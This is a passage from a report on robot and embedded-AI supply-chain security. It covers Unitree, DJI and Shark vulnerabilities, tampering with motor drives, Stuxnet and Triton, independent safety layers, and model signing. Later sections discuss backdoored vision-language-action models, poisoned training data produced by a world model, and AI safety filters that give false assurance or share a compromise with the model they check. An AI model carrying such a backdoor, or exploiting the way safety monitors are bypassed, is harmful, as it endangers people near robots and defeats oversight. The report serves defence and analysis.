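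According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), so many models had the same flaw because Unitree developed all of their firmware from one codebase. Makris and Finisterre warned that an infected robot could search for others nearby and infect them without human help. Makris said an intruder might block further firmware updates by adding a program to the robot's startup routine. A fix sent over the internet would then never reach the compromised robots. Secure boot could block such a change only if its chain of checks extended to the startup routine.

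The researchers had contacted Unitree in May. They told IEEE Spectrum that the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. The statement IEEE Spectrum quoted contains no version number that owners could compare with their robot's.

At least one Unitree robot dog was still vulnerable to something similar the following spring. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) shows the musician and video maker Benn Jordan running commands on one through its Wi-Fi password. The demonstration does not prove that Unitree's fix failed, because a robot whose owner had never updated it would behave the same way.

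### Status reports from the G1

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) examined what the G1 humanoid sent over the internet. During a ten-minute recording on 9 September 2025, the robot sent a status report of about 4.5 kilobytes every 300 seconds. The report contained battery readings, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of each joint, and a list of running services. The robot connected to the receiving servers within five seconds of starting and reconnected if the connection was interrupted. The researchers found no notice to the operator and no request for consent.

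The paper also describes the robot as a surveillance device that could record meetings and map buildings. The G1 has cameras, microphones and a laser scanner, and its programs share their data over the robot's local network without encryption. But the researchers acknowledge that their limited inspection could not confirm that sound or images went to the outside servers. Some later accounts omit this qualification. A figure caption in *Hacking Embodied AI*, an overview by the security company Recorded Future, presents the transmission of audio and video as a finding.

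The amount of data is also unclear. One 4.5-kilobyte report every five minutes comes to about 1.3 megabytes a day. But the paper gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second for the connection to one server. Over a full day, that rate would produce about 11 gigabytes, more than 8,000 times as much. The higher rate might have been a short burst, or it might include other traffic. If it was continuous, the robot was sending far more than the status reports the paper describes. A ten-minute recording, long enough for only two or three reports, is too short to show which explanation is correct.

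Other parts of the paper deserve caution too. It reports hardcoded Bluetooth keys and a fleet-wide key that protects the robot's configuration files, yet it calls the G1's security the most mature its authors have seen in a commercial robot, and its comparison table lists the G1 as having no hardcoded secrets. The lead author's company also develops the AI security tool that the paper recommends.

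The researchers say they reported their findings to Unitree before publication. Piacente's *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* gives a second-hand account that Unitree replied once and then stopped answering. In its statement of 29 September, Unitree mentioned "network-related issues" but did not say whether the status reports would change.

### UniBLEed and the 2026 fixes

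Unitree's dealings with researchers improved after these disclosures. It opened an official channel for reporting flaws in November 2025, and Laflamme found its security staff prompt and respectful when he reported two flaws in the Go2. Both flaws let an attacker run commands as root, and both affected versions 1.1.7 to 1.1.11, although in 1.1.11 one of them affected only the EDU edition. Unitree told him it had released patches in version 1.1.13. It will probably leave one of the flaws in the EDU edition, which it sells to researchers and developers, because of those customers' needs. They presumably want to send the robot low-level commands, and an attacker can use the flaw to exploit the same openness.

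On 27 August 2026, Laflamme published UniBLEed, a larger piece of work on the G1 EDU. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two separate ways to gain root access to the computer that controls the robot's movement. CVE-2026-76639 requires access to the robot's network and has a severity of 8.7 out of 10. CVE-2026-76640 requires the attacker to be within Bluetooth range.

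The Bluetooth attack depended on a mistake in Unitree's cloud service. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, explains that a G1 gave any nearby device an encrypted copy of its secret key, which only Unitree's cloud could decrypt. This should have been safer than the shared keys of 2025, but the cloud decrypted the key for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could change the robot's Wi-Fi settings and then exploit a memory error to take control. Laflamme warned that an intruder could switch off collision detection or replace the AI models on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds.

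Xakep, a Russian security magazine, lists versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 on the first hardware revision as affected and reports that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots. The official records, including INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), cover all G1 EDU firmware up to 1.5.2. Paganini describes an attack on "any G1", which goes beyond this evidence because Unitree sells the ordinary G1 as a separate model. Laflamme also showed one robot attacking another, but only with two robots in one room.

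Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published, and paid him a $5,000 reward for the two attacks. The cloud route now works only for someone whose account is linked to the target robot or who already has its key. Anyone who collected keys before July might still be able to use them on a robot with old firmware.

It is less certain whether the firmware has been fixed. In late August, The Hacker News could not identify a version that fixed either flaw. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), from the small British news site Modern Robotics & A.I., said on 4 December that Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack. Laflamme had not tested it. G1 EDU owners should install that version or a later one, but it would be sensible to keep the robot on an isolated network until somebody has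 checked the fix.

### How one flaw reaches a whole fleet

If an attacker needs a week to extract the secret key from one robot, extracting the keys of 1,000 robots would take about 19 years if each has a different key, but only a week if they all share one. This is why the 2025 Bluetooth flaw was so serious. Separate keys solve the problem only if the service that stores them properly controls who receives them, which Unitree's cloud failed to do.

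Home robots have had a similar problem on a larger scale. In early 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a games controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved he owned it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that the servers accepted that token for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. Azdoufal could watch their camera feeds, switch on their microphones and produce floor plans of strangers' homes. He told the news site The Verge, which contacted DJI.

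DJI installed patches on 8 and 10 February without any action by owners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Engineer receives $30,000 for exposing a vulnerability affecting 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners*. DJI said it had found the problem itself in late January, but it later also credited two independent researchers and agreed to pay Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his discoveries. Lautier, in *DJI va payer 30 000 dollars au bidouilleur*, adds that DJI was then still working on another serious flaw and promised a full update within a month.

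The American company SharkNinja made a similar mistake with its vacuums. Each vacuum had its own certificate, but anyone who extracted one could use it to send commands to other vacuums in the same region of Amazon's cloud. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, quotes a security tester who calls this "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation establishes what they may do. Shark's servers correctly recognised each certificate but gave it too many permissions.

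The researcher, known as tokay0, saw about 674,000 Shark devices respond to a probe in 24 hours. He took control of only one other vacuum, which he also owned, so 674,000 is an estimate of how many devices an attacker might reach. SharkNinja fixed the problem on 20 July 2026, more than four months after he says he reported it.

| Robot | Mistake | Who was within reach | Where the repair was needed |
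|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go1 | A key to an undisclosed remote-access service | Online robots running the service | Unitree's access key, then the service on each robot |
| Several Unitree models, 2025 | The same Bluetooth keys in every robot | Robots within Bluetooth range | Firmware on each robot |
| Unitree G1 EDU, 2026 | A cloud service that released keys to non-owners | Robots within Bluetooth range | Cloud service, then firmware on each robot |
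| DJI Romo | A token that worked for other people's robots | Nearly 7,000 vacuums, over the internet | Cloud service |
| Shark vacuums | A certificate with excessive permissions | Vacuums in the same cloud region | Cloud service |

One advantage of central control is that DJI and SharkNinja could protect every customer after such a discovery by changing their own servers. A firmware flaw remains in each robot until that robot is updated, and some robots never are. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a new database of robot flaws in which only about half of the robot entries (127 of 255) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Some makers may have fixed flaws without announcing it.

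Most of these findings come from researchers testing their own machines, and the accounts do not report criminals exploiting what they found. However, Recorded Future mentions an attack on home robots in which a remote hacker made Ecovacs vacuums broadcast obscenities and racial slurs.

### Support channel, careless design or backdoor?

AHA! calls the Go1's remote-access service a backdoor, and many news reports repeated the word. The term means something different here than it does in "model backdoor". Some security specialists call any hidden way into a system a backdoor, while other people take the word to mean that somebody put the access there to spy or cause damage. The distinction matters politically because some US politicians want the government to designate Unitree a supply-chain risk.

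Recorded Future argues that the label makes little difference, since owners can face unexpected access either way. The immediate danger is the same, but the right response depends on whether the maker was careless or planted the access. The maker's next update is probably the remedy for carelessness, but it could be another attack if the access was planted.

The Go1 service looks most like a support channel that Unitree failed to disclose. CloudSail is a commercial product for controlling equipment remotely, and it ran on the robot under a recognisable name. A maker that wanted to spy could have hidden it better. But owners did not know the service was there, and a support channel can be used for spying whatever its original purpose. "Backdoor" is a fair term if it means hidden access. ZME Science notes that the researchers do not claim to know whether the access was intentional.

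The 2025 Bluetooth flaw is better explained by careless design than by intent. The robot needed some way to receive Wi-Fi settings, and using shared keys and failing to check incoming text are common mistakes. Makris was less willing to choose between deliberate flaws and "sloppy development", and told IEEE Spectrum that both answers were "equally bad".

The G1's status reports are also consistent with ordinary support. Joint temperatures and battery readings help a maker diagnose faults, though this doesn't excuse sending them without telling the owner. Evidence that the robot was secretly sending sound or video would make ordinary support a much less plausible explanation.

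UniBLEed combined a missing ownership check with ordinary programming errors. DJI and SharkNinja also failed to limit what a valid credential could do, so there is no need to assume that Unitree's mistake was deliberate. None of these cases contains good evidence of planted access.

### What evidence of intent would look like

A piece of evidence E helps to distinguish sabotage from carelessness only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. In terms of odds,

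P(planted | E) / P(careless | E) = [P(E | planted) / P(E | careless)] × [P(planted) / P(careless)]

A hardcoded key is likely in both cases, so the first ratio on the right is close to 1 and finding the key should hardly change anyone's opinion. A quick repair is similarly weak evidence, because a dishonest maker would want to fix the flaw as much as an honest one would, in order to appear honest.

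Deliberate concealment would be much stronger evidence. Examples would be code that stops sending data when it detects monitoring software, removes its own entries from the robot's logs, or disguises camera images as routine battery reports. A hidden login that accepts a secret known only to a few people would also be suspicious, as would activation of the function only at certain customers' sites. The return of a flaw in a slightly different form after the maker had removed it would be suspicious too, although careless companies sometimes reintroduce old mistakes.

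The best evidence would usually be inside the company, such as a written instruction to add the access, a record of who changed the code and why, or server logs showing that staff had used the access without a support request. Outside researchers rarely see any of this. Even those records might not show that the company was responsible, because an employee or an intruder could have made the change without its knowledge.

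An owner can still check from outside whether a G1 sends more data when its microphones and cameras pick up more, by recording its internet traffic for several weeks in rooms with and without people talking. Encryption would hide the contents of the traffic but not its volume, and continuous video would be hard to conceal in 1.3 megabytes a day.

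## Motor controllers and safety functions

Recording what a robot sends over the internet tells its owner little about what passes between its computer and its motors. Each joint and wheel of the warehouse robot has a motor controller, or drive, whose firmware is the last software to act before something moves. Because the drive also measures the movement and reports it to the rest of the robot, a harmful change to its firmware could make the robot move wrongly and hide the error. Robots that work near people therefore have safety functions, which should prevent injury whatever the other software does. How well these work depends largely on how separate they are from the parts that might be compromised.

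### Three loops and an encoder

A typical drive controls its motor with three feedback loops, one inside another. In simplified form:

- Position loop: v* = Kₚ(θ* − θ)
- Speed loop: i* = Kᵥ(v* − v) + Kᵢ∫(v* − v)dt
- Current loop: adjust the motor's voltage until i = i*

Here θ, v and i are the measured position, speed and current, and an asterisk marks a target value. The gains K are constants that set how strongly each loop reacts to an error. If Kₚ is 5 per second and a joint is 10 degrees from its target, the position loop sets a target speed of 50 degrees per second. When 2 degrees remain, the target speed is 10 degrees per second, so the joint slows as it arrives. The speed loop converts the target speed into a target current, and its integral term adds more current if a heavy load holds the joint back. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, so the innermost loop, which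 regulates current, controls how hard the joint pushes. That loop often runs 10,000 times a second or more.

The drive measures current itself, but position and speed usually come from an encoder, which counts small steps as a shaft turns. With N steps per revolution, the angle is 360° × count / N, and the speed is the change in angle divided by the elapsed time. To calculate a wheel's speed across the floor, the drive also needs the gear ratio and the wheel's diameter, which it stores as settings. Other settings limit the current, speed and range of movement.

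The main computer usually communicates with the drives over a fieldbus, a small network built for precise timing. The computer sends targets and receives positions, speeds, currents and fault codes. In many robots it is not connected directly to the encoders, so its information about the robot's movement is only as accurate as what the drives report.

### Small changes to an industrial arm

An attacker may be able to disrupt a robot by changing a setting, without rewriting any firmware. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this on an ABB IRB140, a caged arm that can carry 6 kilograms. The researchers halved the gain of the loop that positions the arm's first joint. When the arm then moved in a straight line, its tip strayed from the normal path by less than 2 millimetres. A joint with a lower gain lags further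 behind its target, and a straight line requires several joints to stay in step. Even a 2-millimetre error can ruin a workpiece, and a slightly misplaced weld could weaken a car body.

Larger changes could cause violent movement. Badly chosen gains can make a joint overshoot its target, and false calibration data can make it jump because the controller misjudges where the joint is. The researchers prepared settings meant to force the motors past their structural limits, but did not run them on equipment that had cost about $75,000 to set up. A technician who normally operated the robot reviewed the altered files and judged that they would be destructive.

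They also altered the display of the teach pendant, the handheld unit an operator uses to steer and program the arm. It showed manual mode with the motors off when the arm was in automatic mode with the motors on. An operator who believed the display might have stepped into the arm's reach.

Quarta and colleagues got in over the network, using fixed passwords and programming errors in the ABB controller's software. ABB fixed or mitigated these flaws. Nobody had planted them, so this was not a supply-chain compromise. But the controller did not check signatures on the firmware for its internal computers, so it would have accepted an image altered upstream. The researchers also examined a remote-access router from eWON, whose products robot makers resell with their support contracts, and found a flaw that let an attacker read the router's configuration without logging in.

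Drives themselves have had flaws more recently. Siemens' *SSA-027652* (2025) describes one that affects three SINAMICS models. Tenable's *CVE-2025-40594* (2025) explains that an attacker could reset an affected drive to its factory settings without the required privileges, or manipulate its configuration using privileges left over from an earlier session. Siemens rates the flaw's severity at 6.3 out of 10, partly because an attack requires local access and some action by a user. It published the advisory in September 2025 and added a fixed version for one of the models, the S200, in March 2026.

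Drive configuration software deserves the same attention, because engineers use it to write settings to many machines. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *CISA ICS security advisories (AV26–151)* (2026) lists vulnerable versions of ASDA-Soft, the program that configures Delta Electronics' servo drives. Neither this notice nor the Siemens advisory is evidence that anyone has tampered with a drive.

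### A speed limit that reads low

Suppose the base of the warehouse robot must stay at or below 250 millimetres per second when a worker is nearby. Its drives are in speed mode, which means that the main computer sends them a target speed instead of a target position. The wheels are 200 millimetres in diameter, but altered firmware calculates as if they were 160. The drives therefore report only 80% of the true speed. When the main computer requests 250 mm/s, each speed loop adds current until the reported speed reaches 250, and by then the true speed is

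v = 250 / 0.8 = 312.5 mm/s

Kinetic energy is ½mv², so it rises by a factor of (312.5 / 250)² = 1.5625, or about 56%. A 200-kilogram base would carry 9.8 joules instead of 6.25. Its braking distance would also grow by about 56% if the brakes applied the same force. The main computer would receive a reading of 250, the same speed it had requested.

A separate safety controller might catch this, depending on where it gets its speed reading. The table is for a controller that stops the base at any speed above 260 mm/s. The last column covers a different fault, in which the wheel encoder itself counts 20% too few steps.

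| Source of the safety controller's reading | Altered drive firmware | Altered wheel encoder |
|---|---|---|
| The drive's report | Reads 250, no stop | Reads 250, no stop |
| The drive's encoder, wired directly to the safety controller | Reads 312.5, stop | Reads 250, no stop |
| A sensor of its own | Reads 312.5, stop | Reads 312.5, stop |

Connecting the safety controller directly to the shared encoder protects against a bad drive but not a bad encoder. A separate sensor protects against both, unless someone has also configured the safety controller with the wrong wheel diameter.

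The base might also detect the error without extra hardware. In ten seconds it would travel about 3.1 metres instead of 2.5, and the laser scanner it uses for navigation would detect the difference. But because wheels sometimes slip, navigation software may correct for the mismatch without raising an alarm.

False speed readings are less useful to an attacker when the arm follows a timed series of positions. If the drive still measures position correctly, the position loop keeps the joint on schedule despite the false speed reading. The attacker would have to falsify the position reading too, which would put the gripper in the wrong place, and a camera could detect that error.

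### Stuxnet's centrifuges

The best-known attack on motor drives is Stuxnet, malware aimed at the centrifuges of a uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, Iran. Security companies discovered it in 2010. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two separate attacks within Stuxnet, one on the motors and one on the plant's protection system.

Stuxnet's attack on the motors began in 2009. Each controller it targeted managed 164 centrifuges through frequency converters, which set the motors' speed. Stuxnet raised the rotors' speed from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. This would increase the outward force on a rotor by about 80%, since that force grows with the square of the speed. About a month later, Stuxnet slowed the rotors to 120 revolutions per minute and brought them back up, which took 50 minutes. The rotors passed through speeds at which they vibrate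 and can break.

In this attack, Stuxnet produced false speed readings simply by suspending the controller's normal program, so the speed values in its memory stopped updating. Any screen that displayed those values would have shown the last normal figure, which looked right because the speed hardly ever changed. Workers could still have heard 164 motors slowing almost to a stop if they had taken off their ear protection.

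Langner found that Stuxnet replayed recorded data during its older attack, which targeted the protection system, a set of valves and sensors that isolated failing centrifuges and released excess gas pressure. Many accounts instead place the replay in the later attack, which changed the motor speeds. In the older attack, Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and showed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. It probably also miscalibrated the pressure sensors so that the small controllers in charge of the relief valves would treat any pressure as normal.

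The amount of damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* argues that it could explain why so many centrifuges crashed in a short time. But the centrifuges often broke anyway, and Langner points out that no outsider knows how many controllers were infected.

The early version of Stuxnet needed someone to open an infected configuration file in Siemens' engineering software, perhaps from a USB stick. The later version could spread on its own between computers on trusted networks, and contractors carried it into the plant on their laptops and USB sticks. This fits the definition of a supply-chain compromise fairly well, because the malware arrived through tools and services that the plant trusted. It arguably meets ENISA's stricter test too, because the contractors were the first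 victims and the plant was the second. The case does not show that anyone altered Siemens' products before delivery. Langner mentions that earlier saboteurs had supplied Iran's nuclear programme with manipulated mechanical and electrical equipment, which is a much clearer example of a supply-chain compromise.

### What safety functions do

Three safety functions are especially common in robots.

| Function | What it does | What it leaves uncovered |
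|---|---|---|
| Safe torque off | Blocks the power that a motor needs to produce torque | It does not brake the motor or hold up a load |
| Protective stop | Halts the robot when a safeguard detects danger, such as a person entering a scanner's zone | Dangers that the safeguard cannot detect |
| Safely limited speed | Monitors the speed and triggers a stop if it exceeds a limit | Harm at speeds below the limit |

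Safe torque off usually has its own circuit inside the drive, which blocks the signals to the power transistors. In a good design, the firmware that runs the three control loops cannot override this circuit. An arm also needs spring-loaded brakes that close when power is lost. A protective stop may slow the robot in a controlled way, then either cut the power or keep it on to hold position. For a certified safety function, engineers have had to show, under standards discussed later, that dangerous failures are sufficiently unlikely.

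The ABB arm had a safety board made mostly of relays and simple circuits, which users could not reprogram. The emergency stop button on the pendant was wired to this board, so it should have worked even when the display showed false information. But an operator who thought the motors were off would have had no reason to press it. Some robots rely more on software. In the code of ABB's YuMi, a two-armed robot that works beside people without a cage, Quarta and colleagues found signs that an attacker could switch between manual and automatic mode without the operator, but they had no YuMi to test this on.

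### Triton and the safety controllers

In 2017, attackers used malware known as Triton to target the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The plant used Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, to shut down its processes in an emergency. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the malware to a Russian government research institute. The intruders moved through the plant's office and industrial networks to reach the safety system. According to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, they gained remote access to a workstation engineers used to program the controllers.

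CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* explains that Triton added its own code to the firmware in the controllers' memory. Each controller had a physical key switch to prevent unwanted changes, and GCVE's *ICSA-18-107-02* reports that the malware required this switch to be in the "PROGRAM" position. An official update quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2018) warns that once the malware was installed, an attacker could run code on the controller with the key in any position, including "RUN".

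The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns Targeting Critical Infrastructure Worldwide* summarises an indictment alleging that the conspirators wanted the safety system to operate unsafely while appearing normal. Instead, their malware caused a fault, and the controllers shut the plant down twice. According to Automation World, a failed check between redundant units triggered a safe shutdown. The redundancy worked, but the plant was also lucky, because a version of Triton without the bugs might have stayed hidden until a real emergency. In 2019, Miller, Brubaker and colleagues confirmed in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that the same attackers had broken into a second critical facility.

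The Triton attackers broke into the plant's own networks rather than arriving inside a supplier's product, so the attack was not much like a supply-chain compromise. On the same day, the Department of Justice announced charges over a campaign that was much closer to one. According to that indictment, Russian intelligence officers broke into makers of industrial control systems between 2012 and 2014 and hid malware called Havex in genuine software updates. Through these updates and other methods, they infected more than 17,000 devices. Havex gave them access to victims' networks and searched for control equipment, but the indictment does not describe any physical damage from it.

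An attacker who compromised a robot maker's update service could combine Havex's delivery method with Triton's target if the service distributes firmware for both the drives and the safety controller.

### Can an independent safety layer contain everything above it?

The argument for an independent safety layer is that it can stop a robot from moving too fast, whatever the cause. A safety controller measures the robot's speed and cuts the torque when the speed exceeds a limit, so it should work equally well against a backdoored VLA, stolen ROS 2 keys or a bad firmware update.

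Some made-up numbers show how much independence is worth. Suppose one robot in 1,000 suffers a compromise each year that makes it move dangerously, and the safety layer fails one time in 1,000. If the two events are independent, only one robot in a million will be dangerous each year. But if one compromise in ten also disables the safety layer, the probability is

1/1,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/10,000

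or about a hundred times higher. Making the safety layer more reliable against random faults would hardly change this result, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from attacks that reach both layers.

The speed example shows the value of separate sensors, and the same issue arises with sensors that detect people. A mobile robot may use one laser scanner for both navigation and protective stops to save money. This is acceptable if the safety controller receives the scanner's signal directly, but not if the signal first passes through navigation software that an attacker could alter. Either way, a fault planted in the scanner would affect both uses.

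Separate firmware is harder to confirm from the outside. A CISA bulletin (2026) lists a single advisory for both Schneider's ordinary Modicon M580 controllers and their safety version. This suggests that the two products share some code, though it doesn't prove that any flaw disabled a safety function. A board of relays, like the one in the ABB arm, avoids the problem because it has little or no software to alter. But relays can do only simple things, such as cutting the power when somebody opens a gate. They can't calculate how fast the hand of a seven-jointed arm is moving. A robot that works close to people needs that kind of calculation, so its safety layer will contain software that somebody has to write, update and protect.

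If a robot's controllers come from separate suppliers, an attacker who wants to cause injury may have to compromise two companies. But products with different brand names can contain the same code. *Public ICS Disclosures* (Coyle, 2026) reports that ABB's AC500 V3 controllers inherited three vulnerabilities from CODESYS, a supplier of software for industrial controllers. A month later, *CISA ICS security advisories (AV26–265)* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026) listed CODESYS among the vulnerable software in a Festo product. A company that bought one controller from ABB and another from Festo might therefore have less variety in its software than it thought. A second supplier also gives an attacker who only wants to stop the robot another way to do it, since either controller can trigger a stop.

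The assumption that the configuration is protected may be the weakest in practice, because owners have good reasons to change safety settings. Of the 20 robot users who answered a survey by Quarta and colleagues, about 30% found the default safety measures too limiting for some uses, and 60% had customised them. The sample is far too small to represent the industry, but it shows that a change to the safety settings is not suspicious in itself. Some drives accept new settings over the network without a password by default, although owners can protect the safety settings with one.

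Triton shows that a physical key protects a controller only if the key is kept in the right position. The FBI recommends locked cabinets, an isolated network for the safety system, regular audits of the keys, and an alarm on operators' screens whenever a controller is in program mode. The warehouse company could also record the robot's safety settings, or a hash of them, at installation and compare them at each service. This would catch an unannounced change to a speed limit, but it would be less reliable against altered firmware, which could display the old values while using new ones.

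Even a completely separate safety layer can stop only the dangers it can measure. The ABB arm's 2-millimetre error would not trip any ordinary speed or force limit, and neither would a backdoored model that slowly opened the gripper and dropped a crate. A good safety layer makes injury from uncontrolled movement much less likely, but the warehouse robot's owner needs other defences against theft, spoiled goods and many kinds of sabotage.

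### When a humanoid has to stop

All of this also assumes that stopping a robot makes it safe. That is usually true of a fixed arm with good brakes, but a humanoid on two legs needs motor power to stay upright, so cutting the power can create a new danger.

Consider a hypothetical humanoid that weighs 60 kilograms and is 1.6 metres tall, with its mass spread evenly from head to foot. Suppose it loses torque at the ankles and falls like a plank. Its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, which releases

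E = mgh = 60 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 470 joules

This is about 75 times the energy of the 200-kilogram base at its speed limit. The head hits the floor at √(3gL), where L is the robot's height. That is roughly 6.9 metres per second, more than 27 times the 250 mm/s limit. A real humanoid with limp knees and hips would crumple instead of falling straight, so its head would probably land more slowly, but its weight would still fall on anyone underneath.

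There is also very little time to react. If the same robot is leaning forward by 2 degrees when its ankles go limp, it will be leaning by about 20 degrees one second later. Its centre of mass will then be nearly 30 centimetres in front of its ankles, well beyond its toes.

Alternatively, the safety controller could let the robot crouch or kneel before cutting the power. This takes perhaps two seconds, during which the leg drives, balance sensors and balancing software must all work properly, and the attacker may have compromised any of them. If the fault is in a VLA that controls only the arms, kneeling is probably the best response. If it is in the firmware of the leg drives, keeping them powered for two more seconds may be worse than a fall. The controller's response therefore has to depend on why the robot is misbehaving, whereas the main attraction of an independent safety layer was that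 it could respond the same way whatever the cause.

Keeping people at a distance helps, but the distance is large. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres while the robot kneels. To finish kneeling before the person comes within its 1.6-metre falling range, the robot has to react when they are nearly five metres away. Many of the jobs developers have in mind for humanoids, such as working alongside people in a kitchen or at an assembly line, would be impossible if the robot had to kneel whenever someone came that close.

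Hardware can solve part of the problem. A robot with a wide wheeled base, like the one in the warehouse, stays upright without power unless it is moving fast or carrying something heavy up high. A humanoid could have brakes that lock its joints, which would help when it is standing still with both feet on the floor but not in the middle of a step. It could also have a small, separate balance controller, with its own motion sensor and firmware, used only to lower the robot to the ground. That controller would still depend on the leg motors and the electronics that power them.

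VerWey's parts lists include brakes and a safety controller for a typical industrial arm, but neither for a humanoid. The lists are illustrative, so some humanoids may have both. A buyer should ask the maker what happens to the robot after each kind of stop, and how much of the normal software must work for that to happen.

### AI models as safety filters

Certified safety functions can't detect every danger. An arm that slowly carries a knife toward someone's face may stay within every speed and force limit. Some developers therefore use AI models as safety filters, which check whether a planned action is dangerous before the robot carries it out. One approach uses a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen if the robot takes a particular action. The filter rejects the action if the model predicts a collision or a spill.

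Such a filter can be useful, but it provides a different kind of protection from a safety function such as safely limited speed. Safely limited speed compares one measured number with a fixed limit, and engineers can work through the ways that comparison might fail. A world model's prediction depends on billions of trained weights, and nobody can list all the scenes in which it will be wrong. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) uses the term "predictive safety illusion" for a confident but false prediction that makes a dangerous action appear certified.

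The filter may also share much of its supply chain with the model it checks. Both may use the same camera images, run on the same computer and load the same software libraries. If developers built both on PaliGemma, a backdoor in PaliGemma could affect both the robot's actions and the filter's checks. Training data can also link them. The survey warns that a compromised world model can produce many poisoned examples for training other models. A VLA trained on those examples might learn a dangerous movement as normal, and a filter that used the same world model would predict that the movement was harmless.

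A sensible arrangement lets the filter slow the robot or request a stop, but never raise a limit or cancel a stop. The certified functions would then still work even if an attacker controlled the filter completely. The attacker could still stop the robot at a bad moment, which would be a nuisance with the warehouse robot but could make a humanoid fall on someone standing next to it.

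## Signatures, bills of materials and what they prove

Safety functions limit the harm a bad part can do once installed, while signatures, build records and parts lists help a buyer reject the part before installing it, or find it after somebody else discovers the problem. These records are easy to overrate, because a supplier who calls a file "verified" could mean that nobody has changed the file since its release, that a particular party released it, or that it is harmless.

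| Record | Has the file changed? | Who released it? | Is it harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | Reveals any change | No evidence | No evidence |
| Digital signature | Reveals any change | Shows whose key or account signed it | No evidence |
| Build provenance | Reveals any change after the build | Shows which system built it, and from what source | No evidence |
| Independent rebuild | Reveals changes made during or after the build | No evidence | Shows only that it matches its source code |
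| Bill of materials | Helps only if it includes a hash | Names a supplier, but does not prove the name is right | Helps only to find parts with known flaws |

A signature check does not run the model, so a backdoored checkpoint passes as easily as a clean one from the same publisher. Tests that run the model cannot rule out a backdoor either. Google (2023) conceded in an early proposal for model signing that a signature leaves some questions about a model unanswered.

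### Signing a model

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that one signature can cover a whole set of files, including the weights, settings and datasets. A publisher can sign with a long-lived key, as firmware makers usually do, or use Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to ordinary online accounts. With Sigstore, the process is roughly as follows:

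1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher logs in with an existing account. The program creates a new pair of keys, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the public key to the account.
3. The program signs the manifest with the private key and then discards that key.
4. Sigstore records the signing in a public log.
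5. The publisher uploads the signature as a separate file beside the model.

The buyer's program hashes the downloaded files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry. The buyer also has to specify which account should have signed the model, because anyone can get a valid Sigstore signature in their own name, and a program that accepted every valid signature would accept an impostor's. The instructions for IBM's older Granite language models in *Granite trust, safety and security* therefore name both an IBM account and IBM's login service.

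This method leaves no long-lived key to steal. The log is public, so a publisher can watch it for signatures it did not make. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* adds that anyone can check a model's signature against the log.

A signature protects only the files in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes signing only the weights as common practice, which leaves an attacker free to alter the accompanying templates and settings. Signing and checking the whole bundle would prevent the attack, but publishers on open model hubs rarely do this. A VLA's accompanying files may contain the numbers that convert the model's output into joint movements, and an attacker who changed those numbers could make the arm move too far without touching the weights.

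Converting a model also breaks the link to the publisher's signature. A robot's onboard computer has limited memory, so a developer may store each weight with fewer bits, a step called quantization. This produces a new file with a new hash. A buyer could repeat the conversion and compare the two results, but the comparison only works if the settings are the same. The software environment can also change the result, since some programs round after a multiplication and again after an addition, while others round only once, after both.

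*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion exactly, partly because the file format has no field for the software environment. Liu and Tsai still worked out the missing settings for four of the repositories and re-created seven of eight files exactly on a standard type of processor. They also found a single compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. The study covered a format used mainly for language models, so its figure of zero may not apply to VLAs, but the warehouse company would have the same problem if it downloaded a VLA that a stranger had compressed.

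### Provenance and rebuilding

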